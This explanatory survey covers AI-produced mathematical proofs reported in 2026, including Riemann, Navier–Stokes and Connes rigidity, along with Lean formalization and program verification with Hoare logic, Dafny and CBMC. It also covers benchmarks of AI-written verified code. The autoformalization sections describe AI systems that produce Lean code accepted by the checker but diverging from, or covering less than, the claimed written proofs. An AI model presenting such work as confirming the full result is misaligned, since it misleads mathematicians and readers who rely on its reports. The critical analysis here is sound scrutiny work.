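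Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the computer checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He has also released a draft explaining the methods to other mathematicians, as the Hong Kong site unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News that the rules came from "a pre-AI era." In early December the institute had not decided whether a proof that relied so heavily on Claude could win. No journal had published a complete human-readable account by then.

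### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, September 2026

The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether a three-dimensional fluid flow that starts smooth must stay smooth forever. On 8 September OpenAI released a paper with a proof that it need not, because some solutions "blow up" after a finite time. The Lean code is in a repository that OpenAI described as containing formalizations of the paper's results.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the paper with the code and concluded that they contain different proofs. To show how this can happen, they first gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that

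p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. The false proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which can't be right because it gives −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. The model found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof. The theorem is true and the code proves it, but anyone who took the code as confirmation of the original argument would be mistaken.

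Bastounis and colleagues examined two estimates from OpenAI's paper in detail. One concerns the equation Nφ = F on a torus (a square with opposite edges joined), where Nφ is the rate of change of the unknown function φ in a fixed direction and F is a known smooth function. To control the first m derivatives of φ, OpenAI's paper uses the first m + 4 derivatives of F, but the closest Lean theorem uses the first m + 5.

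The extra derivative in the Lean proof comes from a different calculation. Both proofs write F as a sum of waves with frequencies k, whose contributions must have a finite sum. Solving for φ uses one derivative. The paper then uses three more to make the contributions shrink like 1/|k|³, the smallest whole-number power for which the sum converges in two dimensions. The Lean code uses four instead of three, which makes them shrink like 1/|k|⁴. The Lean estimate is weaker because it requires more derivatives of F, but F is smooth and has as many as either method needs.

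The other estimate bounds a term involving the pressure, and it helps show that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two solutions' velocities, but the Lean bound also depends on how quickly that difference changes from place to place. The paper cites a published theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof uses only a special case that is much easier to prove and compensates with an additional inequality. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment rather than almost every moment.

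Bastounis and colleagues show that a mistake in either of these two estimates could have gone unnoticed, because Lean never checked them in the form they take in OpenAI's paper. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they recommend that mathematicians review the paper as they would any other. Based on a preliminary look, they also expect substantial mismatches in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

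Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, machines have checked one of them, and the other still needs human referees.

The derivation has good but not unanimous support, since lean4lean rejects the arena's "navier-stokes-euler" test, whose name matches OpenAI's repository. Hansen's opinion on whether the formal statement is the intended one carries some weight, since he is a critic of the release and had studied the code closely. Still, Mathlib's definition of the Riemann Hypothesis has had much more public examination than this statement has.

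### Why a translation can drift from the original

In autoformalization, an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks that go by this name. In the easier one, somebody has already translated the theorem correctly, and the AI has to produce a Lean proof of it, using the written proof as a guide. In the harder one, the AI has to translate a whole text so that every definition and argument keeps its meaning.

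In systems for the easier task, the AI typically proposes a Lean proof and revises it until Lean accepts it. No step compares the result with the written proof, and if the written proof is wrong, the AI can succeed only by departing from it. Translating the accepted Lean proof back into English doesn't solve this, because somebody still has to check the translation and compare it with the written proof.

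#### A theorem about faithful translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do the harder task perfectly. They imagine a textbook that lists polynomials and picks one of them, p. It defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation

p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The remark is elementary algebra if n exists. If the equation has a solution for every n, there is no smallest exception and r is undefined, so a faithful translator would have to refuse to translate it.

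Deciding whether n exists is harder than the halting problem. A well-known theorem lets us turn any computer program into a polynomial equation that has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. So n exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. Even a machine that could tell whether any program halts on a given input might have to check infinitely many inputs to decide whether n exists. Bastounis and colleagues then make the problem harder by defining n with more layers of "for all" and "there exists". There is no limit to how hard it can get, which they summarize by calling faithful autoformalization harder than any computational problem.

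Lean would not catch the error if a translator formalized the statement instead of refusing. For example, the simpler polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0. A translator can define n with a Mathlib function that returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Because the set is empty here, n is 0 in Lean, r is 1 and the identity is true. The code compiles, although the textbook's n does not exist.

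The theorem assumes that a translator must give either a faithful translation or a correct refusal for every text of this kind. A translator that is allowed to answer "I don't know" avoids the problem, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy one would often have to give that answer. A translator could also write the missing assumption into the formal statement, as in "if n exists, then …", so that readers can see it. People who read the textbook face the same difficulty, since nobody has a method that settles every such case.

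The loop that rewards any valid proof is a better explanation than the theorem for the Navier–Stokes mismatches. The theorem doesn't explain them, since they did not involve undefined numbers and a careful reader could find them in finite time.

#### Mistranslated books and very long statements

In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote members of the Lean community who checked the results. Jack McCarthy examined a book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements had been formalized, and he could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in the algebraic geometry book, the AI had proved the results already in Mathlib and failed on everything else. These volunteer spot checks cover whole books but are not a systematic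 audit. Meta had tried to check that the translations were faithful, mainly by having other AI models judge them.

Even experts struggle to check a statement that rests on a large amount of new code. Xena describes a Lean proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the statement depends on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the relevant definitions. Some of these define the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases that fit no general pattern. Xena reports not having met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully, and calls Axiom's proof of the statement by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

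That reasoning guards against only some errors. A proof is good evidence that the list leaves nothing out, but poor evidence that everything on it belongs there. If the code defined one of the sporadic groups incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no valid proof. But if a definition were too broad and let in extra groups, the theorem would become easier to prove.

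Authors can make this kind of review much easier by including a table that matches a paper's results to Lean declarations and notes where the formal version differs. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026), a paper on algebraic structures built from groups, has such a table. For example, one formal definition requires a graph to have degree at least 7, while the paper requires only 5. The difference is harmless because every random graph the paper uses has a larger degree. The paper also identifies a lemma that Lean did not check because the formal proof takes another route. A similar table for Navier–Stokes could have listed the differences that Bastounis and colleagues had to find by hand.

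### The Connes rigidity conjecture, August 2026

A group is a set with an associative operation that has an identity and in which every element has an inverse. From any group G one can build an algebra of operators, its group von Neumann algebra L(G). Very different groups can have the same algebra. In the early 1980s Alain Connes conjectured that L(G) determines G if G meets two conditions. G must be ICC, meaning that every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, and it must have property (T), which restricts how it can act on spaces of vectors.

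On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture by an internal version of its model Astra. The counterexample is an infinite family of groups that satisfy the conjecture's two conditions and share the same algebra, although no two of them are isomorphic (identical up to renaming their elements). Weisstein records the conjecture as disproved in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, an entry in the online encyclopedia MathWorld. He adds that the family also answers a later question by Sorin Popa, who asked whether only finitely many such groups can share an algebra.

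Two groups with four elements show the basic idea. One is the numbers 0 to 3 with addition modulo 4. The other is pairs of bits, with each bit added separately modulo 2. They are not isomorphic, because any pair of bits added to itself gives 00, whereas 1 + 1 = 2 in the first group. If we write 0 to 3 in binary, the only difference is that addition modulo 4 carries from the low bit to the high bit. For both groups, the algebra consists of all functions on a set of four points. It retains the points but not how the group adds, so it is the same with or without the carry.

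These small groups don't refute the conjecture, since each of their elements has only one conjugate. *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) explains how OpenAI's "binary-carry" construction avoids this problem. It takes two infinite groups that differ in a similar way and combines each with a third group, H. In one of the infinite groups, adding any element to itself gives the identity, but in the other, some elements give the identity only when four copies are added together. The identity is the only element of H with finite order, so combining the groups with H preserves this difference, and the two combined groups are not isomorphic. Their algebras are the same because H moves the underlying points in matching ways.

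Zhou had found a different counterexample with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, five days before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou's construction and OpenAI's both work because the algebra does not encode how the points add. Zhou keeps the component groups fixed and changes only how one acts on the other. A paper on Anthropic's website, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, gives a third counterexample that uses groups of integer vectors and matrices. A critic defending the conjecture would therefore have to find a fault in all three constructions.

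The machine checking is much less complete for Zhou's counterexample than for the Riemann Hypothesis. Zhou used Lean only for selected parts of the argument, then reorganized and checked the text himself. His version, Lean 4.32.1, still had the Collatz bug, but ordinary Lean code could not trigger it. *Lean Pool* (2026), which describes an AI-maintained archive of formalized mathematics, lists a "conditional formalization" of the counterexample. A conditional formalization proves its result from stated assumptions, which have to be established separately.

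The refuted statement is almost certainly the one Connes made. Mathematicians already considered it too broad, and Cyril Houdayer had formulated a narrower version for higher-rank lattices. These highly structured groups were the main examples that inspired Connes, and the counterexamples leave the narrower conjecture open.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

According to Xena, the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew after its October release had no Lean code. This is weak evidence that formalized results are safer, because a single sign error led to all three withdrawals and about 55% of the 722 manuscripts had no Lean code. An error in a manuscript picked at random would more likely than not have been in an unformalized one. Xena had no reason to expect the formalized results to fail its four tests, but nobody had yet run the tests on many of them.

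A more common problem is that the Lean proof is valid but covers less than the paper claims. One manuscript claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Xena calls this an impressive achievement in its own right, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" next to the title could easily conclude that a machine had confirmed the whole conjecture.

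OpenAI has released even less about some other claims. On 26 October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. The result is related to another of the Clay Institute's prize problems. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, so outsiders could not check the derivation, the statement or the prose. At a Royal Society meeting three days after the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London complained that AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

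### Accepting a proof that nobody has read

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes results that Lean has verified but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority." In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he says he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

Friedman argues that people come to understand a claim by trying to doubt it. For example, someone who tries to imagine a straight line meeting a circle in three points will fail, and will understand from the attempt why it can meet the circle in at most two. He also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic. Lean automates the skeptic's part and can force the prover to justify every step, but someone who reads the certificate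 hasn't gone through the dialogue and doesn't understand the mathematics any better.

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a related argument against proofs of computer programs, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because many people read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use it in other work. They thought nobody would do this with formal proofs of programs, which are long and tedious, so those proofs would not earn the same trust.

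One reply is that mathematicians already depend on authority. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" because no researcher can check every result personally. By Friedman's standard, most mathematicians don't know many of the theorems they cite. They trust referees, but referees can miss errors, and those who reviewed Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture could not certify it.

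Trusting a Lean certificate also differs from trusting an expert's word, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's proof within a day, without needing his permission or his knowledge of number theory. Hindustan Times considers the worry that one computer is just checking another's work. It answers that the two kinds of software are very different, since AI models are statistical and fuzzy while Lean's checker follows fixed rules literally. Someone who only reads about the result still has to trust the people who ran the checks, but those people work for different institutions and used different programs.

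De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's argument is now somewhat weaker against the Riemann proof, because people apply the social process to what the check relies on. Nobody has read the proof's 17 million lines, but many people have read the definition of the Riemann Hypothesis, used Mathlib and tried to break the kernels. The argument is still fairly strong against a theorem whose definitions fill thousands of lines that no person has examined.

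Neither reply helps anyone understand the proof. Bastounis and colleagues quote a September 2026 declaration, initiated by 25 Fields medalists, which warns that solving problems is only a proxy for "conceptual understanding and insight." They note that mathematicians want a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis largely for the ideas it might contain, and that few will look for those ideas in millions of lines of code. Friedman is right about this, and it is a reason to keep studying the proof, though not to doubt the theorem.

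Formal checking can also help people understand a proof. Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, still had doubts about a difficult theorem of his and asked for a formal check. A team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean with only minor corrections. According to Lean's account of the project, the team simplified the proof before fully understanding it, and Scholze said the software helped in finding a way through "the thick jungle that this proof is." The team wrote the Lean code themselves over many months and learned the argument as they went. Alpöge and his readers, by contrast, have to start from finished code without comments.

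## Proving and refuting claims about programs

A proof about a program needs a formal statement to prove, because a program is a list of instructions and is neither true nor false. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the usual form for these statements, now written {P} S {Q}. It means that if condition P holds when program S starts, and S finishes, then condition Q holds at the end. P is the precondition, Q is the postcondition, and together they form the program's specification.

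The idea of proving claims about programs is older than the notation for doing so. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) describes a 1949 talk in which Alan Turing suggested that programmers write definite assertions about a program, so that someone else could check them one at a time. *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) credits John von Neumann with a similar early proof.

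Hoare's rule for an assignment works backwards from the postcondition. If x < 10 must hold after x := x + 1, the rule replaces x with x + 1 to get the condition that must hold before, x + 1 < 10. Repeating this for every instruction turns a claim about code without loops into an ordinary formula that contains no program instructions. Loops are harder because the number of repetitions usually depends on the input.

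### A loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n

Here is a small program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
method AddUpTo(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires 0 <= n
  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i * (i + 1) / 2 == s
    invariant i <= n
  {
    s := s + i + 1;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines are the precondition and the postcondition. The two `invariant` lines make up a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the first pass through the loop and after every pass. For n = 4, the pair (i, s) takes the values (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 6) and (4, 10), all of which satisfy s = i(i + 1)/2 and i ≤ n.

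The invariant lets the verifier replace the loop with a few formulas, called verification conditions:

| What the condition shows | Assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The invariant holds at the start | n ≥ 0 | 0 = 0(0 + 1)/2 and 0 ≤ n |
| Each pass preserves it | s = i(i + 1)/2, i ≤ n and i < n | s + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2 and i + 1 ≤ n |
| The result is right at the end | s = i(i + 1)/2, i ≤ n and i ≥ n | s = n(n + 1)/2 |
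| The loop ends | i ≤ n and i < n | n − i ≥ 0 and n − (i + 1) < n − i |

The second condition holds because i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) equals (i + 1)(i + 2)/2. In the third, i ≤ n and i ≥ n together give i = n. The last condition is that n − i shrinks with each pass but can't fall below 0, so the loop must stop.

Dafny passes conditions like these to the SMT solver Z3, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, does much the same. The solver proves a condition by showing that no values satisfy its assumptions and violate its conclusion. Dafny normally produces no derivation that a small kernel could check, so its trusted base includes the solver and the code that generates the conditions.

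A condition can fail even when the program is correct. If the user forgets the line `i <= n`, the solver can refute the third condition with n = 3, i = 5 and s = 15, since 15 = 5·6/2 but the correct sum is 6. The loop never reaches these values, because it stops at i = 3. They are a counterexample to the attempted proof, so the user has to strengthen the invariant rather than repair the code.

### Searching for a failing run

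Lourenço, Frade and Pinto distinguish two ways to remove a loop before calling a solver (*A Generalized Program Verification Workflow Based on Loop Elimination and SA Form*). Tools such as Why3 and Boogie, the intermediate language that Dafny uses, rely on invariants. Bounded model checkers such as CBMC, a tool for C programs, instead copy the loop's body a fixed number of times and search the resulting program for a failing input, so the user does not need to find an invariant.

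For the sum with k = 3, the formula starts with i₀ = 0 and s₀ = 0. For each j from 0 to 2, it then contains two rules:

- If i_j < n, then i_{j+1} = i_j + 1 and s_{j+1} = s_j + i_{j+1}.
- Otherwise, i_{j+1} = i_j and s_{j+1} = s_j.

The solver looks for an n ≥ 0 such that the loop has finished (i₃ ≥ n) but the result is wrong (s₃ ≠ n(n + 1)/2). It finds none, which proves the program correct for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The search excludes n = 4 because the loop then needs one more pass than there are copies, so i₃ ≥ n does not hold.

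A real bug can hide just beyond the bound. If someone translates the loop into C with 32-bit signed integers, the largest number that fits is 2,147,483,647. The sum for n = 65,535 is 2,147,450,880, which fits. The next one is 2,147,516,416, which doesn't, so the first error occurs on pass 65,536. A search with k = 65,535 reports no failure, and a search with one more copy finds n = 65,536. (The postcondition needs wider numbers than the program does. In 32 bits, n(n + 1) already overflows at n = 46,341, where the program's answer is still correct, so the tool could report a failure that comes from the specification.)

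CBMC can check whether the bound was large enough by adding an "unwinding assertion" after the last copy of the loop body, which requires the loop condition to be false there, as described in the CProver manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding*. With k = 3 and no upper limit on n, the solver refutes this assertion with n = 4, so the user knows that the search was incomplete. If the precondition limits n to at most 3, the assertion holds and the search has covered every run, so the result is a full proof. CBMC can often work out a sufficient bound by itself, as it does in the tutorial *Loop unwinding* for a loop over an array of ten elements.

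Without such a check, a small bound can hide even an obvious failure. The CProver manual gives the example of a loop that runs 10,000 times before an assertion that always fails. If the bound is too small, the search never reaches the assertion. The `--partial-loops` option lets the search leave the loop early and find the failure, but it may also report runs that the original program could never have, because no real run leaves the loop at that point.

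### Which arithmetic the machine uses

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that can't contain the target, and repeating. If the remaining part runs from position lo to hi, the usual formula for the middle is (lo + hi)/2, rounded down. Over unbounded integers, it is easy to verify that this midpoint lies between lo and hi, because lo ≤ hi implies 2·lo ≤ lo + hi ≤ 2·hi.

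The claim is false in 32-bit signed arithmetic. Take lo = 1,500,000,000 and hi = 1,600,000,000. Their sum, 3,100,000,000, is too large, and in Java it wraps around to −1,194,967,296. Half of that is −597,483,648, which is not a position in any list. A bit-level solver can find such failures without building a list. The user asks for two 32-bit numbers with 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi and (lo + hi)/2 < lo, and the solver returns a pair like this one.

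Bloch (2006) reports in *Extra, Extra* that the mistake went unnoticed for two decades in a binary search that Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested in his book *Programming Pearls*. Bloch's own version in Java's standard library had the same bug for about nine years, until it broke a user's program. Ordinary tests missed the bug because it occurs only with lists of about a billion entries or more, which Bloch says were inconceivable when Bentley wrote the book.

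Bloch concludes that programmers have to test a program as well as prove it correct. That is good advice, but the tests that people could run in the 1980s would not have caught this bug. A proof with the right axioms would have caught it, because the proof would have failed at the step that computes the midpoint. Hoare's 1969 paper already gave a choice of axioms for adding 1 to max, the largest number a machine can represent: the sum might not exist, might stay at max, or might wrap around to 0. Programmers have to pick the axiom that matches their machine.

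One repair is lo + (hi − lo)/2, which never produces a number larger than hi. Bloch also suggested a version for C that added two signed numbers and then reinterpreted the result as unsigned. He corrected it two years later because it relied on signed addition wrapping around on overflow, as it does in Java, whereas the C standard leaves the result undefined.

Verifiers handle integer overflow differently. Dafny's `int` type is unbounded, even in compiled programs, so the proof of the sum above applies to the Dafny program but not to a copy that uses 32-bit integers. Verus requires a proof that each addition of fixed-width integers stays in range, so it would reject the original midpoint formula unless the user limited the size of the list.

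### Runs that never end

Both methods work best on safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. If a program violates one, a finite run can show it, such as one in which the program reads position −597,483,648 of a list. Anyone can confirm the violation by repeating the run. No finite run can show that a program never terminates, because the program might still stop later.

Hoare's own first example illustrates the gap. It divides x by y by repeated subtraction:

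`r := x; q := 0; while y ≤ r do r := r − y; q := 1 + q`

All the variables are non-negative integers. The invariant x = r + y·q proves that when the program finishes, q is the quotient and r is the remainder. But if y = 0, the program keeps subtracting 0 and never finishes. Hoare's proof is still valid, because {P} S {Q} only describes runs that finish. Logicians call this partial correctness. Total correctness also requires every run to finish.

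To prove total correctness, one adds the assumption y > 0 and finds a quantity that decreases with every pass through the loop but can't decrease forever. Apt and Olderog use r, which falls by y each time and stays at or above 0. Turing proposed the same kind of argument in 1949.

Showing that a program never terminates requires an argument about an infinite run. When y = 0, r never changes, so the loop condition y ≤ r stays true. On a machine where q wraps around, the whole state eventually repeats, which a computer can check in finitely many steps. With unbounded integers, q keeps growing and no state repeats, so we need a proof that the loop condition always holds, as we would for a Collatz sequence that grows forever.

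### Limits on proof rules

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem covers properties of a program's behavior, such as whether it ever returns 0, but not properties of its text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines.

Even modest claims about programs can be undecidable. Given any program M, we can write a new program that runs M, ignores its result and then returns the list [2, 1]. The claim "whenever this program finishes, its output is sorted" is true exactly when M never halts. A method that decided this claim for every program would therefore solve the halting problem, which no method can do.

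The theorem doesn't rule out proving particular programs correct, as with the sum, but no proof system can do this for every correct program. *Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification* (Cook, 1978) considers statements of the form {true} S {false}. Since nothing satisfies "false", such a statement is true exactly when S never finishes. No sound proof system with checkable derivations can derive all the true statements of this form, just as none can derive every true claim that a Turing machine never halts.

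Cook also asked whether Hoare's logic is incomplete because of its rules for loops and assignments or only because of the arithmetic they depend on. Even the claim that x ≠ 1 after x := 0 needs the fact that 0 ≠ 1, which Hoare's rules don't supply. So Cook assumed that the user could take every true statement of arithmetic as given, and that the language of assertions could describe the set of states a program can reach. Under these two assumptions, he proved that the rules can derive every true claim {P} S {Q} for a simple language with loops and non-recursive procedures, a result called relative completeness.

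The main step in the proof is to find an invariant for each loop. Cook uses a formula that describes every state the loop can reach after some number of passes. Arithmetic can express this formula because a single number can encode an entire run. The theorem guarantees that a suitable invariant exists, but it is little help in practice because checking the invariant may require arithmetic facts that no proof system can derive.

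The assumption about the language matters too. A computer can decide every assertion in arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, yet Cook showed that Hoare's rules are incomplete there. Suppose s starts at 0, one loop adds the numbers from 1 to n to it, and a second loop subtracts them. The claim that s ends at 0 can be stated without multiplication. But a proof has to describe s between the loops, where it equals n(n + 1)/2, and no formula that uses only addition can define that relationship.

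For some languages, even Cook's two assumptions are not enough. Clarke (1977), in *Programming Language Constructs for Which It Is Impossible to Obtain Good Hoare-like Axiom Systems*, proved this for languages that combine five features, all of which Algol 60 and Pascal had:

- procedures that take other procedures as inputs
- recursion
- global variables
- procedures declared inside other procedures
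- static scope, in which a name refers to whatever it referred to where the programmer wrote the procedure

His proof lets each variable take only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1. A computer can then decide every assertion by trying all the values, and the language can describe every set of states, so both of Cook's assumptions hold. With a complete set of rules, a computer could list all the programs that never finish. This causes no contradiction for programs with only simple loops, because they have finitely many states and a repeated state shows that the program will never finish. But a program with all five features can use its chain of unfinished procedure calls as a queue of unlimited length. This makes the halting problem undecidable, so a complete set of rules can't exist.

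Clarke claimed that removing any one of the five features would make complete rules possible. According to Apt and Olderog, Langmaack and Olderog found a mistake in his argument for removing global variables. A proof system for that case appeared in 1989, in a paper of more than 90 pages. Halpern's *A Good Hoare Axiom System for an Algol-like Language* (1983) kept all five features and obtained relatively complete rules by using an assertion language stronger than first-order logic. This language can describe a procedure's effect before the specific procedure is known.

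### Why solvers answer "unknown"

In daily use, a verifier often fails because a condition contains "for all". Suppose a program has established that each entry of a list a is at most the next one:

for all i, a[i] ≤ a[i + 1].

To prove a[0] ≤ a[3] from the fact that a[i] ≤ a[i+1] for every i, the solver has to apply the fact to i = 0, 1 and 2. It can't try every integer, so it chooses values by rules of thumb, usually based on expressions already in the problem. Each use can introduce a new expression, such as a[4], which leads to another use, and the solver may continue until it runs out of time.

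No fixed number of uses of the "for all" statement is enough to prove a[0] ≤ a[k] for an unknown k ≥ 0. The proof needs induction on k, which SMT solvers generally don't attempt unless the user sets it up. The solver also can't easily refute the condition, because a counterexample would have to satisfy the "for all" statement at every integer. It therefore returns "unknown".

The user can often help by stating the same property differently. If the program instead establishes that a[i] ≤ a[j] for all i ≤ j, setting i = 0 and j = k proves the condition in one step. An answer of "unknown" is therefore not evidence against the program, but a user who sees only that the proof failed may be unable to tell whether the tool answered "unknown" or found a counterexample.

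### Specifications that are too weak

A proof can also succeed because the specification is too weak. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires only that its output be sorted. A program that always returns the empty list satisfies this, since an empty list has no entries out of order. A search for counterexamples won't expose the problem, because the program's output meets the specification for every input.

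When Foley and Hoare proved Quicksort correct in 1971, they required the output to be sorted and also to be a permutation of the input. Weaker versions of the second condition allow wrong outputs. If the output only has to contain the same values as the input, a program can turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. Requiring the same length as well still allows [1, 1, 3]. The specification has to require that each value occur as often in the output as in the input.

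Users can look for loopholes in a specification by asking a solver for wrong outputs that the specification allows. For example, a sorting program given [2, 1] should return [1, 2]. If the specification requires only that the output be sorted, the solver can return the empty list, which is sorted but wrong. This method requires knowing the correct output for some inputs.

A specification is also worthless if no input satisfies its precondition, because every program then meets the specification. Under partial correctness, a program that never finishes meets every specification.

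### Fetzer's objection

All of these results treat a program as a mathematical object. In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer objected that this ignores the physical machine. He argued that an algorithm is a logical structure and so a suitable subject for deduction, but that a program running on a computer is a causal model of that structure. Deduction alone can't establish how a physical device will behave. He concluded that program verification could not, even in theory, guarantee a program's performance with complete reliability.

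Fetzer's argument differs from the complaint by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis that nobody would read or discuss long proofs of programs. Fetzer's applies however many mathematicians have read the proof, since a faulty memory chip can make a correct program give a wrong answer.

*Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter responding to the article, accused Fetzer of misrepresenting the field's goals. It argued that program verification was never meant to provide an absolute guarantee. On this view, a proof shows that a program meets its specification if the compiler and the hardware behave as the model describes. Engineers similarly use mathematics to calculate the load on a bridge, but they have to test the steel separately.

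Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, offers a much shorter refutation of the claim that nobody can ever verify a real program. Verification compares a program with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", any program meets it, including one running on real hardware, and the proof takes one step. The refutation works, but only because such a specification allows the machine to do anything. Once a specification forbids some behavior, a proof about the running program needs an assumption about the machine, as Fetzer maintained.

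The reply in the letter is stronger, and the midpoint bug illustrates it. Bentley's proof assumed something about addition that was not true of real machines. People could correct it by adding 32-bit arithmetic to the model, and they can extend the model to include the compiler or the processor's design. Each extension replaces an assumption with something a machine can check, though some assumption about the physical device always remains.

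Fetzer's objection is less of a problem for counterexamples. If a solver reports that a program fails on a particular input, the user can run the program on that input. If it fails on the real machine as predicted, inaccuracies elsewhere in the solver's model don't matter.

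## Tests of AI-written code that came with proofs

To measure how well AI systems write verified code, researchers give them a formal specification and ask for a program and a proof that the program meets it. A verifier such as Dafny, Verus or Lean then checks the answer. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, call this task vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", where an AI writes code from a description in ordinary language, without a proof.

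The study used 12,504 specifications from earlier benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries. Language models translated many of them from one language to another. In the main experiment, nine models each had five attempts at most of the tasks and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure.

| Language | Tasks | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
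|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

No single model achieved the paper's headline figures, which are those in the last column. The table also doesn't show that a given program is easier to verify in Dafny, because the tasks differ between languages and Verus requires proofs about integer overflow that Dafny does not. *AlgoVeri*, by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, makes a fairer comparison, using 77 classical algorithms that have to meet the same specification in all three languages.

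### Newer results

These 2025 figures are already out of date. *Verina* (2025) is a set of 189 manually curated Lean tasks, each with a description, a specification, a reference program and tests. At least one of the nine models in the vericoding experiment solved 25% of the tasks that the experiment shared with Verina. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports raising the success rate on Verina from 15% to 55% with a small computing budget. The highest figure, 96.8%, comes from *Aristotle Learns to Code*, Harmonic's announcement about its own prover.

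WybeCoder counts disproofs as successes, and Harmonic's results also include them, so these percentages do not all measure the same thing. In Harmonic's example, Aristotle refutes a claim with the list [4, 1, 2, 1, 4] and k = 2. A disproof is useful because it shows the developer that the program or the specification is wrong, but it doesn't produce a verified program. The example also uses `native_decide`, which adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base.

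Much of the progress comes from letting a model revise its work. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, tested ten models on 1,006 problems from the programming sites LeetCode and Codeforces, using Rust and Verus. With one attempt, GPT-5.5 had the best overall results:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Write the program from a description | 97.5% |
| Write the specification from a description | 57.2% |
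| Prove a correct program, given its specification | 13.8% |
| Write the specification, the program and the proof | 6.8% |

On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 proved 48.5% of the programs correct when it had up to ten rounds to fix its errors, compared with 20.5% when it made ten independent attempts. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, found a similar benefit from revision on 250 programming-contest problems in Dafny. GPT-5.5 verified 11.6% of them in a single attempt, while their system, which could revise its answer up to 20 times, verified 56.4% overall and 28% of the hardest group.

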